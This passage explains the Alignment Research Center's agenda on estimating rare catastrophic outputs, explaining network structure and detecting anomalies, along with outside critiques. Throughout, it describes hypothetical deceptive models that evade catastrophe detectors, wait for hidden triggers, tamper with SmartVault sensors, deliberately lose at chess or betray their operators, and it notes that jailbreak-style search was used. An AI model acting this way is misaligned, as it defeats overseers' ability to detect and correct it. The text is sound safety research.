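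A theoretical follow-up, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies versions in which the verifier errs on an arbitrarily small share of random circuits. This makes the conjecture seem more robust, but it also shows where it might fail. There are only finitely many circuits of a given size, so a verifier that could make its error rate small enough with reasonable computational resources would never err, and NP would equal coNP. Anyone who doubts that NP equals coNP must therefore doubt that errors can be reduced that far with such resources.

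### Watching structure form

The conjecture requires only that a suitable π exists, so obfuscation does not refute it. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, for example, have explored obfuscating a reversible circuit by making many small random changes that preserve its behaviour. Someone who sees only the result may be unable to work out what it does. But π could consist of the original circuit and a list of the changes. V could then repeat the changes, confirm that they produce the scrambled circuit, and check the explanation of the original. Whoever scrambled the circuit can easily write down this π, though nobody else may ever find it.

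ARC concluded that it should collect explanations while a network is training, by noting each new piece of structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. In a 2026 account of the agenda, ARC's Michael Winer calls ordinary analysis of the weights hopeless in the worst case, because the structure may be obfuscated. If explanations can be collected reliably only during training, ARC's methods would be of little use to an outside auditor who receives a finished model without a record of its training.

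Winer uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, to illustrate what such an explanation might look like. Since AlphaZero had no training data, a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce every weight. In a sense this program is a complete explanation of AlphaZero, but using it would mean repeating the entire training. Winer suggests supplementing it with a series of programs, each longer than the last and quicker to run. These would describe the same network at different levels of detail, and an estimator might use them as advice.

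Winer described these ideas as half-baked. As of mid-2026, ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure and using it to correct an estimate. Winer thought good toy examples would be a huge step forward, and a continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

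## Autumn 2024: estimating the chance of very rare outputs

While ARC was still looking for a definition of an explanation, it found a more concrete task for its estimators. Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces an output that is too rare for random testing to reveal. The answer is a number, so researchers can check a method against the true rate on small models. They could not check answers this way for questions such as whether a model knows where the diamond is. ARC published its first experiments on the task in October 2024, and the method based on its own ideas performed worse than methods that search for the rare inputs that produce the output.

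Very rare failures matter partly because people use AI systems so much. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas released models answer billions a day. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a billion queries would occur every day. A failure that is rare in testing may also become common after release if the inputs change.

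### The catastrophe detector

Mark Xu described ARC's scheme in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (September 2024). An AI system, M, reads a description x of an engineering project and suggests an action, M(x). A catastrophe detector, C, examines the action and outputs 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. The developer chooses a source of random inputs and estimates

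E[C(M(x))]

which is the average output of the detector, and therefore the probability of a catastrophe. The developer then trains M to make this number smaller. Xu assumes that checking every action with C after release would be too expensive.

Developers already use adversarial training, in which a red team looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and developers train the model until those inputs are harmless. This fixes only the inputs the red team finds. Users may come across others, and attackers may search harder. Xu suggests treating the red team as a source of random inputs. Even if a million attempts fail, each may have had a tiny chance of success, and a good estimator could detect that chance without seeing any attempt succeed.

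Such an estimate could expose a deceptive model. However good the model is at recognising tests, it will probably mistake one for a real situation occasionally and produce a catastrophic plan. An honest model would hardly ever produce such a plan by accident, because catastrophic plans are complicated. The estimate could therefore be quite inaccurate and still distinguish the two models.

For example, suppose C flags an action only when 20 internal measurements are all too high. If a developer finds what makes each one too high, and each cause is present in 1% of inputs, the presumption of independence gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, that C flags an action, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

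Xu also described modelling the activations one layer at a time, but considered that approach fundamentally flawed. For example, a network's first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and pass on both the answer and the input. The second layer then computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. But an estimator that doesn't keep track of how the first answer depended on the input treats the answers as independent coin tosses, and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

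Modelling all the layers together raises another problem. Suppose a function is equally likely to output 0 on all N possible inputs or to output 1 on exactly one of them, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it outputs 1 is 1/(2N). But if the estimator has to describe activations that real inputs could produce, it can give an answer above 0 only by including the exceptional input, which nobody can find. ARC concluded that a good estimate might require assumptions that are slightly inconsistent with each other.

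### How a detector can be fooled

ARC did not know how to build a reliable catastrophe detector. Its default idea was to use a weaker, trusted AI system and give it advantages such as more time, the chance to question M, and permission to flag anything it doesn't understand. The detector would not need to be very good, because even if it would catch a thief in the SmartVault only once in a trillion attempts, a developer could in principle estimate that rate and train M to lower it.

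The scheme fails if some catastrophic actions have no chance of triggering the detector C and M knows which ones they are. A deceptive M could choose only those actions, and its estimated risk would be as low as an honest model's. C might also raise false alarms on some harmless actions, just as image classifiers can make absurd mistakes when someone alters a picture slightly. If an honest model triggers these false alarms more often than a deceptive one triggers real alarms, the estimate can't distinguish the two models.

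ARC hoped to strengthen the detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, so the scheme depended on another unsolved part of ARC's programme. Xu gave the detector a lower priority because he thought ARC was more likely to fail at the estimation.

The choice of inputs is a further weakness. A deceptive model might wait for something the red team cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle it expects somebody to solve one day. Even an accurate estimate over the red team's inputs would then miss the danger.

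### The language model experiments

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the estimation step alone on three small language models with one, two and four layers. These models score every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and in these experiments they always output the highest-scoring one. The harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the output of one particular token, such as "tree".

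The inputs came from eight sources, each of which generated each token independently. One produced hexadecimal characters, another English words in no particular order, and a third fragments of Python code ending in a colon. For each source, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens whose true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found these probabilities by running the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs.

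The estimation methods had a budget equivalent to only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would hardly ever find a target.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which changes the inputs to make the target output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model outputs "tree" only when the input ends in a certain token, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. A researcher can sample from a distribution in which half of the inputs end in that token, then weight each of those inputs by 1/10,000 ÷ 1/2, or 1/5,000. The other half count as zero because they don't produce "tree", so the average is 1/10,000, the true probability.

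The simpler version, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), makes helpful tokens more likely at each position. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's score, and averages this over many inputs to get a number s. It then changes the token's probability from p to q, where

q ∝ p × exp(s/T)

and T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. It still chooses each token independently, so it does badly if, for instance, the target's score is high only when the last two tokens are the same.

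Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring whole inputs. In the same formula, p is now the probability of the entire input and s is the model's score for the target on that input. The method can't sample directly from the resulting distribution, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in the proportions the distribution specifies. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

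The other two methods, which use what ARC calls activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary random inputs and extrapolate from its internal numbers. They don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates how much of the curve lies where the target would have the highest score.

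ARC's more serious attempt was Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before it computes the token scores.
2. Rescale these activations so that they are uncorrelated with each other.
3. Find the direction in which the smallest change would make the model output the target.
4. Split each set of activations into the part along that direction and everything else.
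5. Combine every first part with every second part, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones.
6. Count the share of artificial samples for which the target has the highest score.

A thousand inputs give a million combinations this way, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one at a time. The fifth step applies the presumption of independence, treating the two parts as unrelated because they are uncorrelated in the samples.

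Wu and Hilton measured error with the Itakura–Saito loss,

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

where t is the true probability and e is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss, and some methods often gave 0. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula, ax^c + b, whose constants they fitted using true probabilities. After this adjustment, ordinary sampling does about as well as always guessing the best constant.

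Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD clearly beat ordinary sampling. GLD was barely better than a constant guess. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The results varied a lot between input sources.

### Why ARC still preferred to look inside

This was a negative result for ARC's agenda, though only a first result. Xu had already acknowledged in September that ARC's methods had not beaten importance sampling. The gap may have been larger than the study showed. According to *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the two tested, but ARC did not try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation. However, QLD uses only the end of the network, so it was a weak test of whether explaining the whole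 network in detail would help.

ARC's main argument was that searching for examples must sometimes fail. If a model scrambles its input with SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular 256-bit output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as 0. Treating the output bits as coin tosses gives a reasonable estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ without any search.

To lower an importance sampling estimate during training, a developer would find inputs that produce the bad output and train on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Activation extrapolation, by contrast, could let a developer train against the bad output without having found an input that produces it.

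Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (October 2025) uses the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester could give it fake newspaper articles from that year, but a capable model might detect a mistake, such as an implausible president. Hilton suggested randomising the details that testers can't guess, so that a tiny share of the articles would be convincing. An estimator that examined the model's internals might then detect that the model would behave badly if an article passed a few checks at once.

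An audience member asked how anyone would know which inputs to include. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same difficulty. That is true, but it means that someone using the estimator still has to imagine roughly what the trigger might be. The SHA-256 example shows that search can fail, but not that ARC's methods would work on a trained model with a hidden trigger. ARC went back to simpler networks, and in 2026 its methods beat sampling at estimating rare outputs of networks with random weights.

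### Forecasting rare behaviour in larger models

Wu and Hilton varied the input and used a model that always gives the same output for a given input. Most later researchers have instead asked how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question when it chooses its words at random.

Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be. For each query they measured p, the probability of the unwanted behaviour. They took the ten highest values and fitted a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of queries it would typically take to see a value that high. They then extended the line to the size of the larger set to get the forecast.

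One set of tests used 900 queries about making dangerous substances to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across a wider range of settings. The method assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones and that the risk rises smoothly. If a model produces dangerous outputs only after an unmistakable cue, the risk might not rise until that cue appears.

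To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can express the same instructions in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a vector that discourages refusals, then sampled answers from it and reweighted them to match the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

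Angell and colleagues also found that checking one answer per question greatly understates the risk. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once with its most likely words. With 10,000 random answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Small changes in wording could also raise the risk. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised that to 19%. Another AI model judged which answers were harmful. The researchers acknowledge that a capable misaligned system could produce harm that this judge fails to recognise, a weakness shared by ARC's catastrophe detector.

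*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at an early stage, and its method uses random walks through complete texts. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead steer the sampling while the model is still writing. They pause many partial answers, group them by the model's activations, and continue more of those in the rare groups. They weight each answer to keep the final estimate unbiased.

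They tested this on toxic stories with a true probability of about one in 80,000. Averaged over 40 runs, their best version's estimate was within 1% of the true value, compared with errors of 10.5% for an advanced sampler of a kind ARC had not tried and 34.7% for Angell and colleagues' method. The 1% is partly luck, because the error in a single run was typically larger than the true probability. But estimates varied less than half as much between runs when the early grouping used activations instead of a toxicity score. This somewhat supports ARC's belief that a model's internals help with estimation, although here they only guide the sampling.

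In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused Wu and Hilton's models and target tokens. They objected that Wu and Hilton's adjustment before scoring relies on true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often estimated 0 for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, perhaps because uncorrelated parts can still be related in other ways.

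Their own method searches through possible activations in stages. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes random changes to them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. Multiplying the shares that pass each stage gives the estimate, so five stages that each keep a tenth would give one in 100,000. With a loss that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD did better.

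The 2024 ranking of the methods therefore depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored them, and methods that work with activations now look more competitive. Parulekar and Liu's method still depends on sampling, though, and some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type.

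## 2025: objections to the programme and the matching sampling principle

At the end of 2024, ARC had several partial accounts of what an explanation should be, but no agreed way to tell whether an estimate was good enough. Two researchers who had worked there, Dmitry Vaintrob and David Matolcsi, publicly argued that ARC's plan had too little support. During 2025 ARC adopted a more precise goal. It conjectured that, given a suitable explanation of a network, an algorithm can deduce the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. This matching sampling principle makes ARC's ideas easier to test, but several objections still apply.

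### Whether everything should rest on heuristic explanations

Hilton's October 2024 overview included a diagram in which heuristic explanations supported every other part of the plan. Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC that year, commented that only loose analogies justified giving them that role. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from cellular automata (grids like the Game of Life). Cellular automata can be interesting and useful to physicists without being the foundation of physics. Vaintrob wanted ARC to start from real networks instead. He asked, for example, which independence assumption describes the part of an image model that handles the texture of a cat's fur, and noted that ARC had no guess.

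He also questioned the reasoning behind the builder-breaker method. ARC avoids relying on any special structure in today's networks because training might remove it. Vaintrob thought this concern applied mainly to exact assumptions, such as that some number equals zero. Many of the most useful assumptions in physics remain true after any small change to the system, so training could not remove them unnoticed. A theory based on such assumptions might be robust and much simpler than one that assumes nothing.

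Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. He defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, arguing in part that interpretability research based on human-readable stories had rarely beaten simpler methods at useful tasks. Vaintrob replied that, by that standard, Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his theory to breed better crops. Hilton conceded that ARC had spent too long on an overly specific version of its idea.

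In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob later withdrew one of his criticisms, that statistical guesses and chains of logic are entirely separate. A conversation with the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had shown him how the no-coincidence principle connects the two. Suppose a circuit seems always to output 0. It might do so because it outputs 1 only if a scrambling function produces a hundred zeros in a row, which is extremely unlikely. Or it might be searching for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis when there isn't one. Any full account of why circuits output 0 has to cover both kinds of reason. Vaintrob still expected the most ambitious versions of the principle to fail, because cryptography can hide reasons and some true statements have no proof.

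### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the plan. In May 2025 he published three posts about its obstacles. ARC had supported the project and recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections. In the first post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he gives the ambitious version of the plan about a 0% chance of success, whereas his colleagues usually said 10–20%. He also admits that he never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the plan, so they may have had answers he missed.

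He worried most about what ARC calls empirical regularities. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2, an early language model, predicts "Obama". The full explanation involves the 2008 election and everything that led to it, but none of that history is inside GPT-2. An explanation of the network therefore has to take some facts about its training data as given. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" can also be taken as given, the explanation will never reveal that a model is behaving nicely for strategic reasons.

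ARC did not plan to draw a sharp line between the two. It hoped to define a score for explanations and let a computer search for the best one within a fixed budget. Matolcsi worried that the search might use up this budget on theories the model had not learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory connecting them. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that simply listed them, so the search might run out of budget rediscovering Newton's physics before it found why the model behaves well.

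One commenter replied that gradient descent already makes this trade-off, since it memorises "Obama" and finds more general rules for falling fruit without being told which facts are basic. The commenter suggested that a search running alongside training could treat the same facts as basic. Matolcsi answered that training only has to produce good performance, while the search also has to uncover scheming that doesn't affect performance. His answer is persuasive, because an honest model and a deceptive one can have the same loss.

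A related problem is that people often explain events by someone's goals. A shopper expects food on the shelves because stocking them is the staff's job and the staff are competent. This kind of explanation would fail for the SmartVault, because "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very capable" explains a faked picture just as well as a real one. But in a world full of people and AI systems, no concise explanation can entirely avoid appealing to goals, and Matolcsi never learned how many such appeals ARC would allow.

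He also doubted that every true mathematical statement has a simple reason. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers had found no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore committed to believing either that the conjecture was false or that it was true for a simple reason everyone had missed.

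In 2025 an ARC researcher replied that the most promising goal was more limited than the one Matolcsi criticized. The researcher said that if ARC could develop a formal theory of heuristic arguments and convincingly apply it to neural networks, the theory would probably be useful for something. But after some discussion the researcher agreed that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with empirical regularities, because any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data.

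### Betrayal for the usual reason

Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, questions whether an anomaly detector would catch a deceptive model. Such a model may do everything for the same reason, to gain power in the long run. This explains why it cooperates in training and why it later turns on its operators. A broad definition of "the usual reason" may therefore include the betrayal, but with a narrow one, Matolcsi expects false alarms whenever a robber uses a slightly different drill.

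ARC had an idea for separating sensor tampering from honest work, which was that half-finished tampering leaves contradictory evidence. If an AI fakes the pictures from two cameras but carries out only half of its actions, one camera might show the diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If the AI instead protects the diamond by locking a door, leaving out that action lets the thief in, and both cameras show an empty pedestal. The developer could use the predictor to find what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and reject any plan that could lead to a contradiction.

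Matolcsi thought this test was clever but found cases where it fails. If the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, removing that one action prevents all the tampering, so the pictures don't contradict each other. The test can also wrongly flag an honest AI. If a robber is trying to fake both pictures and the AI defends both cameras, removing half of the AI's actions lets the robber fake one picture, and the two then disagree. ARC had no solution to this case. Matolcsi also couldn't see why the test needed heuristic explanations, since a developer could try deleting parts of a plan without such explanations.

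ARC often worked on an easier problem, safe distillation, in which a slow, trusted system defines the right answer and the detector has to flag when a fast, untrusted system departs from it. Matolcsi's test case is chess. The trusted system examines every possible continuation to the end of the game, which would take impossibly long, and the untrusted system is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move. ARC hoped to detect when the network loses on purpose by matching parts of its calculation with parts of the trusted system's. Matolcsi could not imagine which parts of a neural network would correspond to an exhaustive search.

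### Random sampling as the standard

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) acknowledges that ARC had wanted good estimates but had "no particular benchmark" for judging them. It proposes random sampling as the benchmark. Sampling works on any network, and anyone can calculate its expected accuracy. Hilton gave another reason for the change in his October 2025 talk, saying that when ARC scored explanations in bits of surprise, it was never clear why an explanation had to meet that particular requirement. Under the new standard, an explanation is good if it helps an algorithm make accurate estimates.

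ARC illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe detector that raises the alarm only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the structure of the model and its inputs shows that the three are independent. The probability of an alarm is therefore

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single alarm by sampling alone. Someone who understood the structure could instead estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million runs in total, a million for each.

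The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. In his third post, on low probability estimation, Matolcsi had described a case where they might not be. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies gives a probability of 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue. If the three properties always occurred together, the true probability would be one in 5,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation comes from what people type, so nobody can find it by studying the model.

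ARC answered that an estimator needs to know only as much about such connections as the model does. For instance, a model planning a coup must have some idea of how likely its opportunity is. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but pointed out that such an estimate would poorly predict ordinary misbehaviour, since a model usually has no idea how often it will misbehave. He also said that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what "as much as the model knows" meant.

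Matolcsi doubted that the estimates were possible at all. An estimator good enough for ARC's purposes should eventually be able to estimate how often ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". The text can reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways, and he saw no hope of adding up their probabilities.

### The principle in symbols

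The first version of the matching sampling principle involves these quantities:

- M is an architecture, meaning the general design of a network, and θ is its weights.
- x is a random input, a string of 0s and 1s.
- μ is the network's average output over all inputs, and V is the variance of the output, a measure of how much it varies between inputs.
- π is the explanation, or advice, a string that describes the network's structure.
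- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate answer but allows more time.
- G is the estimator, an algorithm that reads θ, π and ε and returns an estimate of μ.

In ARC's main application, M includes the catastrophe detector, so μ is the probability of a catastrophe. The principle says that every architecture M has an estimator G, and that every choice of weights θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. For every ε above 0, they meet three conditions:

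1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. [G(θ, π, ε) − μ]² ≤ ε²V
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe the running time and typical accuracy of random sampling. For example, if ε is 0.01, G has time for about 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 1 on half of its inputs and 0 on the rest, V is 0.25, so the estimate has to be within 0.005 of the true average. The average of 10,000 random outputs would typically be off by about that much.

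ARC uses the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1 to explain why it expects such estimators to exist. A simple estimate is that the circuit outputs 1 half of the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a gap that large cannot be due to chance, so the circuit must have some structure that the estimate does not account for.

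Perhaps several gates share the same inputs and therefore tend to give the same output. π can then record this, and G can use it to correct its estimate without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, which leaves 1,024 cases. It would not be surprising if 49% of them gave 1 by chance. π then only needs to record that the other 90 bits don't matter, and G can check all 1,024 cases, which takes much less computation than 10,000 samples.

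This circuit also shows why ARC promises only to match sampling. Suppose G has time for only 512 runs. It can check half of the 1,024 cases and assume that the rest split evenly, which typically leaves an error of about 1.1 percentage points. With 512 random samples, the typical error is about 2.2 points. Understanding the circuit only about halves the error, because the remaining cases have no pattern to exploit.

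Matching sampling would not be enough to deal with rare catastrophes. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸ and G has time for a million runs. An estimator that always answered 0 would easily meet the error bound, because a million samples would almost certainly contain no catastrophe either. ARC is also relying on the hope that an estimator able to match sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The example of the three conditions shows that such a gain is possible, but the principle does not guarantee it.

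### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling already meets the first condition and, on average, the second, so the principle would be trivial without the third. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, and a simple calculation from its weights suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer

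100 / 2¹⁰⁰

or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. It has learned the output for a hundred inputs and has no reason to think the others are similar. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why. Once G has read that explanation it can answer 1, but not before.

This approach makes more sense for a network that might be deceptive than for an opinion poll, because a deceptive network would also give a hundred good answers.

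A mechanistic estimator may still use random numbers. Michael Winer gives an example from number theory in the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account of its agenda. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. A sampling method might add up the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers and divide by 1,000. A mechanistic method can add up the same 1,000 scores, but it divides by 2³⁰ because it assigns every unexamined number a default score of 0. If this default is misleading, ARC expects there to be some structural reason that π could supply.

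Winer applies the rule to every part of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they do so in general. It also may not build a complex object from the network and then evaluate that object by sampling. Otherwise the deception could go undetected in whatever the estimator had sampled.

ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton said that its researchers could usually agree on whether a particular algorithm qualified, but could not yet write down a test for other people to apply. This is a serious weakness because the conjecture's other conditions are so easy to satisfy. An outsider can check whether an algorithm is as fast and accurate as sampling, but needs ARC's judgement to decide whether it is mechanistic.

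### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

The first version of the principle has a loophole. For the circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, π could be the number 0.49. G would then output this number and meet the time and error conditions without any information about the circuit's structure.

ARC's repair is to ask a question that π cannot anticipate. It divides the network's input into two parts, a context c and the remainder x. The explanation π has to work for the network as a whole, and only then does chance pick c. G must estimate μ(c), the average output over all x for that particular c. If V(c) is the corresponding variance, the new error bound is

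average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of V(c)

The time limit, the limit on the length of π and the requirement that G be mechanistic stay the same. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, each with its own average, and π is far too short to list all the averages. So π has to contain something that helps with most contexts, and a description of the network's structure is the obvious candidate.

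The bound applies to the average over contexts because no estimator could be expected to handle every context. For example, the network might treat c as a computer program and run it. Some programs are extremely hard to analyse, and π can't help with any particular program because it doesn't depend on c.

ARC has also stated the principle without ε. Let a new network, M′, run M on m random inputs and output the average. One run of M′ is as accurate as m samples from M, so G only has to match one run of M′ in about the same time. This would imply the main version if one estimator worked for every m.

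A similar argument applies to more sophisticated sampling methods, which matters because importance sampling had outperformed ARC's method in 2024. If one treats the sampling method as the network M and its random choices as x, the principle requires a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as the sampling method in the same time. Hilton confirmed that the strongest forms of the conjecture require beating any sampling method, and that ARC had not achieved this for realistic language models.

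In the boldest special case, G gets no advice and must estimate the average output of randomly chosen programs, each with a time limit. G's error must shrink towards zero as it gets more time, so it must eventually approach the right answer for every program, including the few with intricate structure. G would probably have to search for that structure itself.

### Explaining a network while it trains

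The main version is only a claim that a good explanation exists, which is of little use to a developer who can't find it. ARC therefore has another version, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a string of random numbers, s, into weights θ. A second algorithm, F, receives the same random numbers and produces the explanation π. F can take at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The error bound is the same, except that it averages over s as well as c.

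F has access to every random choice made in training, so it can follow T step by step and add to π as structure forms in the weights. ARC hopes to get around obfuscation this way.

If finding π takes as long as finding θ, training takes twice as much compute, which is an alignment tax of 100%. ARC calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". But the conjecture limits F only to a constant multiple of the training time, and that constant could be 1 or 50. The 100% figure also leaves out the compute for the estimator, which a developer would have to run repeatedly to train the model against its estimates.

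G also has to use π without verifying it. Suppose T tries a huge number of random sets of weights and keeps the one with the highest average output. F can detect that T did this and record that the average is unusually high, but the weights contain no pattern that would let G confirm it. In the no-coincidence conjecture, by contrast, the verifier's whole task is to check π. ARC considered requiring G to check π here too, but it would then have to allow G extra time in proportion to the number of weights, which could mean a trillion times as long for a model with a trillion weights. ARC argues that checking is unnecessary, because a proof that F works for a given kind of training would already guarantee accurate estimates on average.

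One possible form for π is a compressed description of the network. ARC reasons that any structure that misleads an estimator should also allow a shorter description of the network. Researchers could first build an estimator for networks that cannot be compressed in this way, since these should behave much like random networks. For any other network, π would be a shorter program that quickly rebuilds it, and the estimator would analyse that program instead. ARC did not know whether F could find the shorter program in the time available during training.

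### Which objections the new goal answers

Vaintrob had complained that too much depended on an untested idea. The matching sampling principle gives ARC many smaller claims to test, though it does not prove the idea right. For a particular kind of network, researchers can look for a mechanistic estimator and compare its speed and accuracy with those of sampling.

The new goal also changes ARC's answer to Matolcsi about the limited budget for explanations. In 2026 a researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC's plan no longer required choosing which behaviours to explain. A network with a trillion weights would get one explanation of about the same size, covering the structure it learned in training. The explanation would leave out countless unimportant details, but G could work those out as it got more time, as it does when it checks the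 1,024 cases in the circuit.

ARC's claim has become bolder as a result. ARC used to expect that some facts about a purely computational system, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, would be regularities that needed no explanation. It now aims to explain all such facts. For instance, given a chess program and its opponent, an estimator should be able to deduce how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than someone could by playing out many games. If ARC can't do this, it can no longer excuse the failure by calling the fact an empirical regularity.

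Only facts about the outside world would still count as regularities, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones that account for the data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should exclude it. This is a good answer in principle, but ARC has not tested it. According to the reply, someone still has to decide which facts about the data to learn, so part of the budget problem remains. Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC had spent very little time thinking concretely about real data.

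ARC is willing to learn about the world by ordinary sampling, on the grounds that nobody has optimised nature to fool us. But sampling helps little with Matolcsi's example of the untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts. If each property appears only twice in 10,000 samples, the data can't reliably show how often all three occur together, and the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of millions.

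The objections to anomaly detection are also unanswered. The principle concerns how often a detector raises the alarm, not how to build one that a clever model can't fool, so ARC's plan still relied on anomaly detection. The 2026 reply agrees with Matolcsi that nothing guarantees the good behaviour of other agents that an AI builds or hires, and says that ARC never aimed to ensure that an aligned AI would succeed in aligning its successors.

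"Train and explain" makes one of Matolcsi's practical worries more pressing. He had imagined ARC finishing its method and taking it to a company that no longer trained models from scratch but kept adding to a base model from 2024. F would then have missed most of the training. Matolcsi believed that ARC considered this a possibly fatal problem and might have to ask the company to start training again from scratch.

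Matolcsi also said he would be extremely impressed, and would change his mind, if ARC found one method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC instead began with random half-spaces and networks with random weights, which have so little structure to describe that π can be empty.

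## 2026: results on random networks and an open contest

In May 2026 ARC published an algorithm that predicts a random network's average output from its weights, without running the network. On wide networks with few layers, it is far more accurate than random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC then offered prizes for better algorithms for networks with random weights. On narrow, deep networks the best entries relied on sampling, while on wider ones an improved version of ARC's method beat ordinary sampling about 200-fold. Trained networks, the ones that matter for safety, remain much harder.

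### Following a distribution through the layers

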